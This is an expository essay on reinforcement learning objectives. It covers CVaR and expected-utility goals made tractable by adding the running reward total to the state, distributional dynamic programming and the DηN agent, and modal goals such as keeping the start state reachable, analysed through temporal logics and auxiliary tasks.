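where Gₜ is the return from time t onwards. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, by Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues at Google DeepMind, relies on this identity. An agent that controls the distribution of cₜ + Gₜ also controls that of c₀ + G₀, as long as the factor γᵗ makes no difference to the goal.

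The designer can choose the starting value c₀. If c₀ = −b, then c₀ + G is the amount by which the return G exceeds a target b. For example, suppose each apple gives a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and the goal is to end with a running total as close to 0 as possible. An agent that starts at −3 collects three apples, and the same agent collects two if it starts at −2.

### From CVaR to a target

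In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, used the running total to reduce CVaR to an ordinary Markov decision process with a larger state space. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula already writes a policy's CVaR as a maximum over targets b. Finding the best policy adds a second maximum, and two maximums can trade places:

best CVaR = max over b of { b + (1/α) · max over policies of E[min(G − b, 0)] }.

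Chow's recursion fails because it swaps a maximum with a minimum, which is not always valid. This reduction avoids the problem.

In the inner problem, the agent starts with c = −b and maximises the expected value of the utility min(c + G, 0), which is the negative of the shortfall below the target. Multiplying c + G by a positive number multiplies the shortfall by the same number, so discounting never changes which action is best. The agent therefore needs to know only the state and c, and some stationary policy on the enlarged state is optimal. The outer problem is a search over the single number b.

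In the four-step example, where α is 1/4 and there is no discounting, the inner problem has these solutions for five targets:

| Target b | After receiving 0 | After receiving 1 | Expected shortfall | b − shortfall/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | safe | either | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.67 | either | either | 0.083 | 0.33 |
| 1 | gamble | either | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | gamble | safe | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| 2 | gamble | gamble | 0.5625 | −0.25 |

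The best target is 1.5, which gives the policy with a CVaR of 0.75. The agent keeps to this policy later because it tracks its distance from the original target and never recomputes CVaR over the remaining rewards.

For a fixed policy, the score as a function of b has a single peak, but the best policy changes with b, so the outer search faces a combined curve that can have several peaks. In the example, a search that starts at the lower peak at b = 0.5 and only moves uphill gets stuck there. Ávila Pires and colleagues instead use a grid of targets, which works because the score can't change too fast between neighbouring targets. They put the maximum rate of change at 1, but when α is below one half the rate can reach 1/α − 1, which is larger. Just above b = 1.5 in the example, the score falls by 3 for each unit increase in b.

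### Distributional dynamic programming

Ávila Pires and colleagues extend the method from CVaR to a broad class of goals. A goal is a function K that gives a score to the distribution of c₀ + G, and their algorithm, distributional value iteration, stores a whole distribution of future returns for every pair of state and running total. In each round, it visits every pair (s, c) and considers every action. For each action, it forms the distribution of

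R + γG′,

where R is the next reward and G′ is a draw from the distribution stored for the next state and the next running total. This step is the distributional Bellman operator. The algorithm then adds c to each outcome, picks the action whose distribution has the highest score under K, and stores that action's distribution. (For some goals, the best choice is a random mixture of actions.) A second algorithm, distributional policy iteration, computes the return distributions of a complete policy, improves the policy's choices in the same way, and repeats.

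For these algorithms to work, K must satisfy a mixture condition. Suppose K scores one family of distributions at least as high as another for every state and running total. If the state and running total are then drawn at random, K must also score the first family's mixture at least as high as the second's. Every expected utility satisfies this condition, but CVaR doesn't. At α = 1/2, a certain 0 has a CVaR of 0 and ranks above an even chance of −1 or 2, which has a CVaR of −1. If each option is replaced with a certain 2 when a fair coin lands heads, the CVaRs become 0 and 0.5, and the order reverses. Bäuerle and Ott's reduction avoids this problem by giving the algorithm the shortfall below a fixed target instead of CVaR.

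The second requirement is what Ávila Pires and colleagues call indifference to γ. If K scores one distribution at least as high as another, it must still do so after every outcome in both is multiplied by γ. The expected shortfall satisfies this, but the probability of beating a target by a margin of 1 doesn't. Certain surpluses of 1.5 and 3 both exceed the margin, so they score equally, but with γ = 0.5 they shrink to 0.75 and 1.5, and only the larger one still exceeds it. Exponential utility also fails the condition, which is why an agent with that goal needs a clock when there is discounting. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the condition is unnecessary if the state also records γᵗ.

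For tasks that never end, the score must also be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a constant L such that shifting the outcomes by an average distance d never changes the score by more than Ld. The expected shortfall satisfies this with L = 1. The squared distance from a target does not, because the effect of a one-unit shift grows without limit as outcomes get farther from the target. If the target is 0, moving a guaranteed outcome from 0 to 1 changes the score by 1, while moving it from 1,000 to 1,001 changes it by 2,001.

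The table applies these conditions to several expected utilities, where x stands for c₀ + G. All of them satisfy the mixture condition.

| Utility of x | Rescaling | Lipschitz | Tasks covered by the guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | yes | yes | fixed number of steps, or endless with discounting |
| min(x, 0) | yes | yes | fixed number of steps, or endless with discounting |
| minus the distance of x from 0 | yes | yes | fixed number of steps, or endless with discounting |
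| −x² | yes | no | fixed number of steps |
| 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | yes | no | fixed number of steps |
| 1 if x > 1, otherwise 0 | no | no | fixed number of steps without discounting |

In a task with at most n steps, value iteration finds an optimal policy after n rounds, whatever distributions it starts from. Even a policy that remembers the entire history can't do better. In an endless task with γ below 1, the gap after n rounds between the best possible score and the score of the stored distributions is at most Lγⁿ times a constant, which depends on how far the starting distributions are from those of actual policies. With γ = 0.9, this bound shrinks by a factor of 100 in 44 rounds. The scores are sure to converge, but the stored distributions may keep changing, because very different distributions can tie for the best score.

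The mixture and rescaling conditions are both necessary. If K violates either one, then in some environment an agent can know the best achievable return distributions exactly, choose the action that looks best according to them, and still act suboptimally. Whether endless tasks require Lipschitz continuity is an open question, but Ávila Pires and colleagues show that the other two conditions are not enough. In their example, the agent can wait or take a reward of 1 and finish, and its goal is to maximize the probability of a positive return. If it expects to take the reward later, waiting one more step doesn't lower that probability, since a discounted reward is still positive. Waiting and taking the reward are therefore tied at every step, and an agent that always breaks the tie in favour of waiting never receives the reward.

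### Why the distribution alone is not enough

Marthe and colleagues proved that, in undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps, storing return distributions without the running total doesn't let dynamic programming optimise any goals beyond expected return and exponential utility. A return distribution describes the rewards still to come from a given state, but these agents lack information about the rewards already collected. In the four-step example with a target of 1.5, an agent at the choice should gamble if it is 1.5 short and play safe if it is 0.5 short. Even if it knows the distributions of the safe reward and the gamble perfectly, it can't tell these cases apart without the running total.

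Some algorithms learn distributions for the original states and pick the action with the best CVaR in each state. In the four-step example, such an agent always chooses the safe option, like the agent that recomputes CVaR when it reaches the choice. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that policies from such methods are optimal for neither static nor nested risk.

The running total, by contrast, is enough to optimise an expected utility without storing distributions. Bäuerle and Ott's original algorithm stores only one number for each state and running total, the best achievable expected utility. Storing distributions does let a designer score a known return distribution under many goals without new learning. It also allows a few goals that are not expected utilities, provided that the number of steps is fixed. One of them gives a score of 1 if the return is certain not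 to be negative and 0 otherwise, so a small chance of a loss is as unacceptable as a large one. For endless tasks, the guarantees cover none of these extra goals, because only expected utilities satisfy both the mixture condition and Lipschitz continuity, as Ávila Pires and colleagues prove. Whether dynamic programming could still optimise some of them is an open question.

### DηN, an agent with adjustable targets

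Ávila Pires and colleagues also built DηN, a learning agent that modifies the earlier agent QR-DQN. QR-DQN's neural network takes an image of the state as input and estimates quantiles of the return for each action. DηN's network also takes the running total c as input. DηN picks the action with the highest expected value of f(c + G), where f is the designer's utility function, and uses the same rule to compute its training targets.

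The simplest tests use a four-by-four grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another. The goal is to end as close as possible to a target return, with γ = 0.997. The researchers trained 30 agents and gave each one targets between −8 and 7. The average error was at most 0.15 for every target, and most of it probably came from targets that no sequence of discounted rewards matches exactly. When the targets were returns the agents had already produced, the error never exceeded about 0.03. In another grid, with γ = 0.5 and only the positive reward, the agents matched targets as small as 0.06 by waiting until discounting had shrunk the reward to the right size.

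For CVaR, the grid offers a safe exit with a reward of 1 and a risky exit with a reward of 3, next to squares that give a reward of −2 half of the time. The risky exit has the higher mean. The same trained agent took the safe exit at small α and the risky one more often as α grew, with only its starting total changed. It also sometimes ended with 0, which is a poor result at any α. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace this to estimation errors that made every action look equally good, so the agent moved at random. Meanwhile, repeated division by γ made its negative running total more negative, until no future reward could make up for it.

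A related test rewards the agent for the best outcomes instead of the worst. The riskiest path gives no reward with probability 1/8, but the most risk-seeking agent ended with no reward only about 3% of the time, partly by luck. After a failed first gamble, the agent could no longer reach its very high target, so every action had the same utility and it moved at random, often onto squares with guaranteed rewards. An agent with a fixed target can have no incentive to increase its return once the target is out of reach.

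Accuracy mattered more in a test where the agent had to finish quickly while keeping a second kind of reward above a limit. The penalty for breaking the limit had a weight of 50, which magnified small estimation errors, and the agent was usually too cautious. With a limit of −6, it could have finished in three steps by accepting some losses, but it averaged almost five.

The hardest test uses the Atari game Pong, in which two players try to get a ball past each other. Agents normally learn to win by as much as possible, but here the researchers asked the agent to reach specific discounted score differences, so it sometimes had to let its opponent score. The table gives averages over 12 training runs.

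| Requested score | Achieved score | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agent came close to every request except 4. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too few examples of high scores. They also cut each game from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. The agent acts 15 times a second with γ = 0.997, so a point after 25 seconds adds only 0.32 to the discounted score, and a point after a minute only 0.07. The experiment therefore shows control only over short stretches of play.

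Training also depended on a technique the researchers call stock editing. The ball and paddles move the same way whatever the running total is, so each recorded transition is valid for any running total. The researchers replaced the recorded totals with random ones before each update and couldn't reproduce their results without this step.

### A better recursion for CVaR

Bäuerle and Ott's algorithm has a weakness that matters for learning. Let v(s, c) be the best expected value of min(c + G, 0) from state s with running total c. It satisfies

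v(s, c) = maxₐ γ E[v(s′, (c + r)/γ)].

This recursion contains no reward term. The rewards affect only c, and the agent finds out whether it has fallen short only when the task ends, which never happens in an endless task. Setting v to 0 everywhere also solves the equation, and Muni and colleagues prove that no other bounded function does. The correct v is unbounded, because the shortfall grows without limit as c falls. Bäuerle and Ott's algorithm converges to the correct v, but only if it starts within a narrow class of functions, which is hard to enforce when a neural network represents v.

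Muni and colleagues fix this by adding back the shortfall that the agent would have if it received nothing more. The new value is v(s, c) − min(c, 0), and its recursion has a reward at every step:

r̃ = min(c + r, 0) − min(c, 0).

In the trajectory with rewards of 1, −3 and 1, the new rewards are 0, −1 and 1. The first reward only adds to the surplus above the target of 0, so the new reward is 0. The loss of 3 uses up the surplus of 2 and leaves a shortfall of 1, and the final reward reduces the shortfall by 1. The discounted sum is −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, which is minus the final shortfall, as required.

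The new value never exceeds r_max/(1 − γ) in size, where r_max is the largest possible reward or loss in one step. Muni and colleagues prove that repeating the recursion from any bounded starting function converges to the correct value, and that each repetition multiplies the error by at most γ. Running totals beyond ±r_max/(1 − γ) need no separate treatment. Every action is equally good above that range because a shortfall is impossible. Below it, a shortfall is certain, so the agent maximises its expected return.

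The running total is still a continuous variable, so the algorithm rounds it to a grid. If all rewards are zero or negative, which a designer can ensure by subtracting a constant from each, rounding down gives a lower bound on the best CVaR and rounding up gives an upper bound. With a grid spacing of Δ, each bound is within γΔ/((1 − γ)α) of the true value.

Muni and colleagues also give a version of Q-learning that doesn't need the transition probabilities. After each observed transition, it updates the estimates for every running total on the grid at once, using the same fact as stock editing. It converges with probability one if the agent keeps trying every action in every original state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. A single run covers all levels α, because only the starting total depends on α.

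They tested both methods on a grid world in which a robot loses 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes slips in an unintended direction. They used 5,000 values of the running total and ten random seeds. As α fell, the robot took a longer route and entered fewer craters. At small α, both methods achieved a higher CVaR than a policy trained for expected return. Q-learning closely matched the exact method except for α between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes. In a separate test, the gap between the upper and lower bounds shrank as the discretization became finer. These results support the theory, but they come from one small environment, and the work does not show that the new rewards help a neural network learn.

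### Is it an ordinary reward after all?

A defender of the reward hypothesis could object that adding the running total to the state is still standard reinforcement learning, since designers always choose what the state includes. If the state includes the running total, a Markov reward can express the goal.

This is correct for expected utilities of an undiscounted return. The designer can pay the agent each increase in utility, f(c + r) − f(c), as it happens. The payments add up to f(c₀ + G) − f(c₀), so their expected sum ranks every policy exactly as the expected utility does. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, use this construction for tasks with a fixed number of steps. With discounting, Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that a similar reward works if

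f(γx) = k·f(x) + (1 − k)·f(0)

for some k between 0 and 1 and every x. The reward is then k·f(c′) − f(c) + (1 − k)·f(0), and k replaces γ as the discount factor. In endless tasks, f must also be Lipschitz. For f(x) = min(x, 0), k equals γ and the formula gives Muni and colleagues' reward.

Skalse and Abate's theorem about utilities of the return still holds for the original state, but their complaint that a special reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment is much weaker once the state includes the running total c. The agent computes c from the rewards it receives, so one formula works in every environment. Adding c does mean accepting that the original state was inadequate, since the same action in the same place now earns different amounts depending on the past.

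For CVaR, the objection is only partly right. For any fixed target, the shortfall gives an ordinary reward on the enlarged state. With the best target, every policy that maximises this reward also has the highest possible CVaR, but the reward doesn't rank the other policies by CVaR. In the earlier choice between a certain 1 and a gamble on 0 or 2, both actions have the same CVaR at α = 1/2, but a target of 1 favours the certain 1 and a target of 2 favours the gamble. Adding the running total doesn't help here, because it is still zero when the agent chooses. A Markov reward on the enlarged state can therefore lead an agent to the best policy for CVaR without expressing the goal in Skalse and Abate's sense.

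The best target also depends on the environment, so the designer can't write it into the reward in advance. A designer with a definite target, such as a debt to repay, doesn't face this problem, and the expected shortfall below that target may describe the goal better than CVaR does.

The mean-variance objective is similar. Xia and Yu's method fixes a number y and maximises the expected value of G − λ(G − y)², which can be written as an ordinary reward once the state includes the running total. It still needs an outer search over y. With discounting, the state must also include the time step, because multiplying the return by γ scales the first term by γ and the squared term by γ².

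Expected rewards cannot express some goals, however much of the past the state records. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that a goal that isn't an expected utility has no equivalent reward on the enlarged state. One example is the goal that treats any chance of a negative return as equally unacceptable. Suppose the agent chooses once between a certain 1 and a certain −1. A policy scores 1 if it never takes −1, and 0 if it takes −1 with any positive probability. Probabilities of 0.5 and 1 therefore score the same, while a probability of 0 scores higher, so the goal fails the one-choice test.

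### What the larger state costs

Adding the running total multiplies the number of states. Suppose γ = 0.9, rewards lie between −1 and 0, and the designer wants to guarantee a CVaR within 0.1 of the best at α = 0.05. Muni and colleagues' bound then requires a grid spacing of about 0.00056. If the grid runs from −10 to 10, each original state needs about 36,000 values of the running total. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a coarser grid may work well in practice.

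The need for data grows more slowly than the number of states. Chávez and Li consider a learner that can sample the outcome of any action in any state. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples that their method needs to find a nearly optimal policy is proportional to

(states × actions × T⁴ × L²)/ε²,

where T is the number of steps, ε is the permitted error and L is the steepest slope of the utility function. The formula counts only the original states, because the learner already knows how the running total changes. With L = 1, the requirement matches the best possible one for expected return. For CVaR, L is 1/α, so at α = 0.05 this general bound is 400 times higher. By this measure, the extra data is mainly the price of concentrating on rare bad outcomes.

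An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment also needs a more detailed model. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study models that correctly predict the expected return of every policy. These models suffice for maximising expected return, but they can leave out risk entirely. In one example, an action's true returns are spread evenly between −2 and 2, while the model predicts a return of 0 with certainty. They prove that planning with such a model can greatly reduce performance on measures such as CVaR, which ignore the best outcomes. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and α = 0.25, there is an environment where the agent loses at least 7.5 in CVaR, although all returns lie between −10 and 10.

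## Keeping the start state reachable

Adding the running total of rewards to the state helps with many risk-sensitive goals because they depend on the rewards the agent actually receives. The instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state" depends instead on what the agent could do. An agent can obey it without ever going back. The agent breaks it by walking through a door that locks behind it, even if it would never have used the door again.

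Modal claims are about what is possible. Skalse and Abate give the example that nothing can travel faster than light, which is a stronger claim than that nothing does. An ordinary reward depends only on the states and actions along the agent's path. Whether the agent has followed the instruction to keep the start state reachable also depends on paths it could have taken but didn't.

Here, the start state is reachable from another state if some choice of actions leads back to it with probability above zero. This is a weak requirement, since a robot with a one-in-a-million chance of getting back still meets it.

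### Rewards that depend on the transition function

Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as a function R◇(s, a, τ) that gives a number for each state, action and transition function τ. For example, the agent might receive 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which the start is unreachable. The rule is the same in every environment, but τ determines which states are penalized.

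In any one environment, τ is fixed, so the modal reward becomes an ordinary reward, R_τ(s, a), with an expected return and a policy order. An ordinary reward R is contingently equivalent to the modal reward in that environment if both give the same policy order. It is robustly equivalent if they give the same policy order for every τ. A modal reward is vacuous if some ordinary reward is robustly equivalent to it.

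A vacuous modal reward can still vary with τ. Suppose a robot earns 1 per parcel in warehouses without one-way doors and 2 per parcel in all others. Doubling every reward in a warehouse doesn't change how policies rank there, so a reward of 1 per parcel in every warehouse gives the same rankings. Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, also leaves the rankings unchanged, however Φ depends on τ. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which no policy can influence.

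Theorem 3 establishes that for any modal reward and any τ, some ordinary reward is contingently equivalent to the modal reward, and that no ordinary reward is robustly equivalent to a non-vacuous modal reward.

The first part of the claim holds because R_τ is itself an ordinary reward and equals the modal reward at every step. For the second part, suppose that some ordinary reward were robustly equivalent to the modal reward. It would then order policies the same way as the modal reward for every τ, so the modal reward would be vacuous by definition.

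The second part is therefore true by definition, and it doesn't show that any particular modal reward is non-vacuous. Skalse and Abate don't prove that the start-state instruction is non-vacuous, but a small example proves it and also gives a stronger result.

### The same trajectories in two environments

From the start state, action a leads to state x and action b leads to state y. In x and y, the agent can stay or try to go back to the start. Going back works only from x in environment 1 and only from y in environment 2. Otherwise, trying to go back has no effect.

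Policy X takes action a and then stays in x forever, while policy Y takes action b and then stays in y forever. Neither policy tries to go back, so each produces the same trajectory in both environments. But policy X obeys the instruction and policy Y breaks it in environment 1, and the reverse is true in environment 2.

Let the modal reward be −1 for each step the agent spends in a state from which the start is unreachable, with γ = 0.9. In environment 1, policy X scores 0 and policy Y scores −(0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −9. In environment 2, the scores swap. Each policy follows the same trajectory in both environments, so an ordinary reward gives it the same expected return in both. An ordinary reward therefore can't rank X above Y in environment 1 and below Y in environment 2, as the modal reward does, so the modal reward is not vacuous.

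This argument doesn't use the Markov property. A reward that depends on the whole history also gives each policy the same return in both environments. Each policy also gets the same score under any utility of the return, variance, CVaR, or any other measure that depends only on the probability distribution of trajectories. The example therefore rules out all of these, while Theorem 3 rules out only ordinary rewards. Adding the running total, or any other record of the past, to the state doesn't help.

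Recording in the state whether the agent is in environment 1 or 2 can help, because the two then become parts of one larger environment. An ordinary reward can then penalize time in y in the first part and time in x in the second. But the designer has to know what each label implies about the way back to the start, and the same problem returns if the labels mean something else in another building.

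A reward based on history can also evaluate policies that test the way back, because an agent that goes to x and tries to return produces different histories in the two environments. But the owner only asked for the way back to stay open, and a robot that keeps checking it has less time for its work.

### Paying the agent to return

A natural shortcut is to reward the agent for actually returning. The table compares four policies in environment 1, again with γ = 0.9, under the modal reward above and under a reward of 1 each time the agent re-enters the start.

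| Policy in environment 1 | Start always reachable? | Modal reward | Reward for returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to x and stay | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Go to y and stay | no | −9 | 0 |
| Go back and forth between the start and x | yes | 0 | 4.74 |
| Toss a fair coin at the start to choose x or y, and return whenever in x | no | −7.56 | 0.76 |

The reward for returning gives the first two policies the same score, although only the first obeys the instruction. It also ranks the fourth policy above the first, because the fourth collects some rewards first, even though it is certain to get stuck in y eventually. The reward also strongly favours going back and forth, which the owner never asked for.

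These mistakes occur in a single known environment where a correct ordinary reward exists. A penalty of 1 for each step in y reproduces the modal column exactly. In environment 2, however, the same penalty would wrongly rank policy X above policy Y.

### Possibility in temporal logic

Computer scientists who verify programs and circuits have long dealt with the same distinction. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula describes a single infinite path with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and a system satisfies the formula if all its paths do. Computation tree logic (CTL) is a branching-time logic, which treats the future as a tree of possible paths. It puts "on all paths" (∀) or "on some path" (∃) in front of every temporal operator. A textbook passage reproduced by Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, writes the start-state instruction as

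∀□ ∃♦ start,

where □ means "always" and ♦ means "eventually". In words, at every point on every path, some path leads back to the start.

LTL has no formula for this. Mike Gordon proves it in his lecture slides by comparing two systems. Suppose that in one building a robot can stay in the hall or move to its charger and remain there. In a second building the charger door is bricked up, so the robot can only stay in the hall. Every path in the second building is also a path in the first, so any LTL formula that is true of all paths in the first is also true of all paths in the second. But "the robot can always reach its charger" is true in the first building and false in the second, so no LTL formula can express it.

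Gordon's proof removes paths, but two systems can also differ in what is possible when their observable paths are the same. Another passage that Farzan reproduces compares two vending machines. The first takes a coin and can then dispense either soda or beer. The second blocks one of its two buttons as soon as the coin goes in. Both produce the same sequences of payments and drinks, so they satisfy the same LTL formulas about those events. However, the second machine can reach a state after payment where beer is already impossible, although the customer has not yet received anything. Lecture slides from ENS Paris-Saclay use a similar pair of systems to show that LTL cannot express "whenever p holds, it is possible to reach a state where q holds".

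LTL can express some properties that CTL cannot, such as that on every path some condition eventually becomes true and stays true. A larger logic called CTL* includes both logics.

Lamport (1998) makes a point in *Proving Possibility Properties* that closely parallels Theorem 3. No LTL formula means "P is always possible", but for any particular system one can write a formula that is valid exactly when P is always possible in that system. The formula contains the system's specification, just as the reward R_τ depends on the environment's transition function.

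Lamport also says that possibility is useful for checking a mathematical model, because a model that doesn't allow the user to press q is wrong. Otherwise, it seems enough to know that a q appears on the screen if someone types it and never appears unless someone does. Checking a model isn't a reason to give a robot a modal goal, so a designer who does so needs some other justification.

His proof method does carry over. One of his examples has two counters, x and y. The system can raise or lower x by 1 at any time, but can change y only when x is 0. To prove that y = 17 is always possible, he specifies how to reach it from any state, by moving x to 0 and then moving y to 17. In reinforcement learning, this would be a policy for a side task. The policy shows that the goal stays reachable, even if the system never follows that policy.

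### Judging a policy by a formula

In a finite environment, a computer can work backwards from the start state to find every state from which it is reachable. It marks the start, then repeatedly marks every state with a possible move into a marked state until nothing changes. Gordon applies this method to a circuit with eight states, where three rounds are enough to mark them all.

The CTL formula describes a whole system, so applying it to a policy takes some care. When all of environment 1's actions are included, the formula is false whatever the agent does, because action b leads to y. But the owner wants to know about the agent's policy, and an agent that never takes b has done nothing wrong.

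One could instead apply the formula to the system that results when the agent follows its policy, as *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) does with formulas in a probabilistic version of CTL. This approach gives the wrong answer for the start-state instruction. Under policy X, the agent stays in x with certainty and never returns to the start, so the formula is false even in environment 1. In a finite environment, a stationary policy satisfies the formula in this sense only if the agent keeps returning to the start forever with probability 1, whereas the instruction only requires that the agent be able to return.

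The instruction needs a combination of the two. "On all paths" should cover the paths that the policy can produce, and "some path leads back" should cover every path the environment allows. The backward search marks states using all available actions, so a policy obeys the instruction if it never enters an unmarked state.

### What a known environment changes

The backward search finds the states to penalise, so an ordinary reward is enough in any one known environment. Skalse and Abate accept this but object that the designer would need detailed knowledge of an environment that may be unknown. They make the same objection to special rewards for concave utilities. For the start-state instruction, they say, the designer would have to list by hand every state from which the start is reachable.

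The complaint about labour is weak when someone has already written down the transition function, because a program can do the listing. The point about unknown environments is stronger, but the paper's remark that a method requiring a model is arguably not reinforcement learning goes too far, because many agents learn a model of their environment while acting in it. Such an agent could run the backward search on its current model and update the penalties whenever the model changed. But the designer would then be specifying a rule for turning transition functions into rewards, which is a modal reward, and the ordinary reward at any moment would be derived from that rule.

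Ordinary tasks can also need a different reward in each environment. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) considers an agent that should reach a goal without passing through a bad state. One action always passes through a bad state on its way to the goal, and the other slips into a bad state with probability p. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, a bad state gives a penalty of c, a slip ends the attempt, and there is no discounting. The expected return is 1 − c for the first action and (1 − p) − pc for the second, so the second is better only if c is above p/(1 − p). The penalty must exceed 1 when p = 0.5 and 9 when p = 0.9, so no single penalty works for every p.

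This problem goes away if the state records whether the agent has passed through a bad state, because a reward of 1 for reaching the goal without passing through one is then correct for every p. Modal goals are harder because no record of the past is enough, as policies X and Y show.

The first part of Theorem 3 covers only tasks that take the form of a modal reward, whose value is already an expected discounted sum, though Skalse and Abate summarise it by writing that an ordinary reward can express every modal task in each given environment. But "you should always be able to return" sounds like a rule that a policy either obeys or breaks. Suppose that in environment 1 the agent takes b with probability p and otherwise takes a, and then stays where it is. An owner who considers all violations equally bad ranks p = 0 first and treats all other values of p as tied. This goal fails the one-choice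 test even though the environment is known, as does the earlier goal that treats any chance of a negative return as equally unacceptable.

A penalty still works in a weaker sense. If the agent receives −1 for each step in an unmarked state and no other rewards, the optimal policies are exactly those that obey the rule. When the agent also has a job to do, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Discounting also makes the penalty smaller the later it begins. Once the agent has lost the way back, it can never regain it, so it receives −1 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, this is equivalent to a single penalty of 10 on entering an unmarked state. If the agent loses the way back at time 44, that penalty is worth only about 0.1 at the start.

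### Reasons for wanting a modal goal

Skalse and Abate justify modal goals on grounds of robustness. They compare the instruction "never enter an unsafe state" with a stricter one that also forbids states from which an unsafe state is quickly reachable. An agent trained in a simulator may underestimate a danger in the real world because of errors in the simulator. Staying away from the edge of a staircase gives the agent some protection against such errors, which it may lack if it merely avoids falling in the simulator.

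A modal goal helps protect an agent trained in a simulator if the simulator has the right possible moves but the wrong probabilities. It doesn't help if the simulator omits the dangerous move. Suppose an agent trains in a simulation of environment 1, learns to go to x, and then works in environment 2 without further learning. It gets stuck in x even though it had the correct modal reward, because the policy it learned doesn't carry over to environment 2 as the goal does.

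### Learning what is possible

An agent in an unknown environment has to learn which states it can get back to the start state from. Skalse and Abate outline a method that gives the agent auxiliary tasks, each with its own reward function R_i and discount factor γ_i. They call each task an affordance, a term from psychology for an action that someone perceives as possible, such as pressing a button. Let V_i*(s) be the highest expected return the agent could achieve on auxiliary task i from state s. The reward for the main task may depend on these values as well as on the current step.

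For the start-state instruction, the auxiliary task pays 1 for entering the start and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor very close to 1. If R is the reward for the agent's ordinary job, they suggest the modal reward

R(s, a, s′) · tanh(V₁*(s′)).

The function tanh is 0 at 0 and rises smoothly towards 1. If the start state is unreachable from s′, then V₁*(s′) is 0, so the agent receives no reward for the step.

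With an auxiliary discount factor of 0.99, V₁*(x) in environment 1 is 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, because an agent in x could return to the start every second step. The multiplier is almost 1 for x and 0 for y. In environment 2 the multipliers swap. If the job gives a reward of 1 per step, the same formula ranks policies X and Y correctly in both environments.

The formula is only suitable when the job's rewards are never negative. Suppose the job gives a reward of −1 per step until it is finished, a common way to encourage speed. Multiplying by 0 removes this penalty, so in environment 1 the agent would do better in y, where it is stuck, than in x.

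It can also hide the danger of getting stuck. If an attempt to return from a state succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent stuck forever, the state's auxiliary value is about 5. Its multiplier, tanh(5), is above 0.999, so the agent loses almost nothing by going there. But a state from which a return is certain but takes 500 steps has an auxiliary value of about 0.33 and a multiplier of about 0.32. Ending the auxiliary task at the first return would fix most of this problem. The auxiliary value would then never exceed 1, and with a discount factor close enough to 1 it would be roughly the highest achievable probability of returning. Subtracting a penalty for low auxiliary values, instead of multiplying, would solve the problem with negative rewards.

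Skalse and Abate use subtraction in their other example, where the agent should avoid states from which it could quickly enter an unsafe state. The auxiliary task gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7, and the modal reward is R(s, a, s′) − V₁*(s′). If the auxiliary task ends at the first unsafe state, the penalty is 1 when the agent can reach that state with certainty in one step, 0.7 when it needs two steps and 0.04 when it needs ten.

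To learn such a goal, the agent keeps separate value estimates for the main task and each auxiliary task. It learns the auxiliary values off-policy, as in Q-learning: it estimates the value of the best behaviour for the auxiliary task while following a different behaviour. Off-policy learning is necessary because if the agent estimated the value of its own behaviour instead, x would have an auxiliary value of 0 under policy X. The agent would then treat the start state as unreachable just because it never went back there.

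After each step, the agent computes the modal reward from its current auxiliary estimates, then uses it to update its estimates for the main task. As the auxiliary estimates approach the true values, the computed reward approaches the true modal reward, provided that the reward is a continuous function of those estimates. A plain penalty for unreachability jumps as soon as the auxiliary value rises above 0, so a smooth function such as tanh is useful. Skalse and Abate expect convergence to be fairly straightforward to prove for small, fully listed state spaces, and expect the method to perform well with neural networks, but they neither give the proof nor test the method.

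Exploration is a concern because an agent that mostly takes actions that look good for its main task may rarely visit the parts of the environment that would improve its auxiliary estimates. One-way doors create a more basic problem. The convergence argument requires the agent to keep exploring forever, but an agent that enters y in environment 1 can't explore anything else. In practice, designers train agents in episodes and return them to the start after each one. They would have to leave these resets out of the transition function, because otherwise every state would have a way back to the start.

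Outside the laboratory, an agent may not get resets. If it is at the start state and doesn't know whether it is in environment 1 or 2, it has no safe action, and it may only discover that it has broken the instruction when it fails to return there. A modal reward can express the goal for an unknown environment, but no learning method can guarantee that the agent meets that goal while it is still learning.

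### Probabilistic CTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces "on all paths" and "on some path" with limits on probability. A formula can require that the agent reach the start state within 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses PCTL for safety requirements because the designer can trade safety against progress by adjusting the required probability.

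Skalse and Abate suggest replacing the auxiliary tasks with PCTL formulas and letting the reward depend on whether each formula is true. They point to *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) for a way to learn whether a formula is true. Its method uses sampling to test whether some policy reaches given goal states with a probability above a threshold. This test suits a modal goal because it concerns the best available policy, not the one the agent is following.

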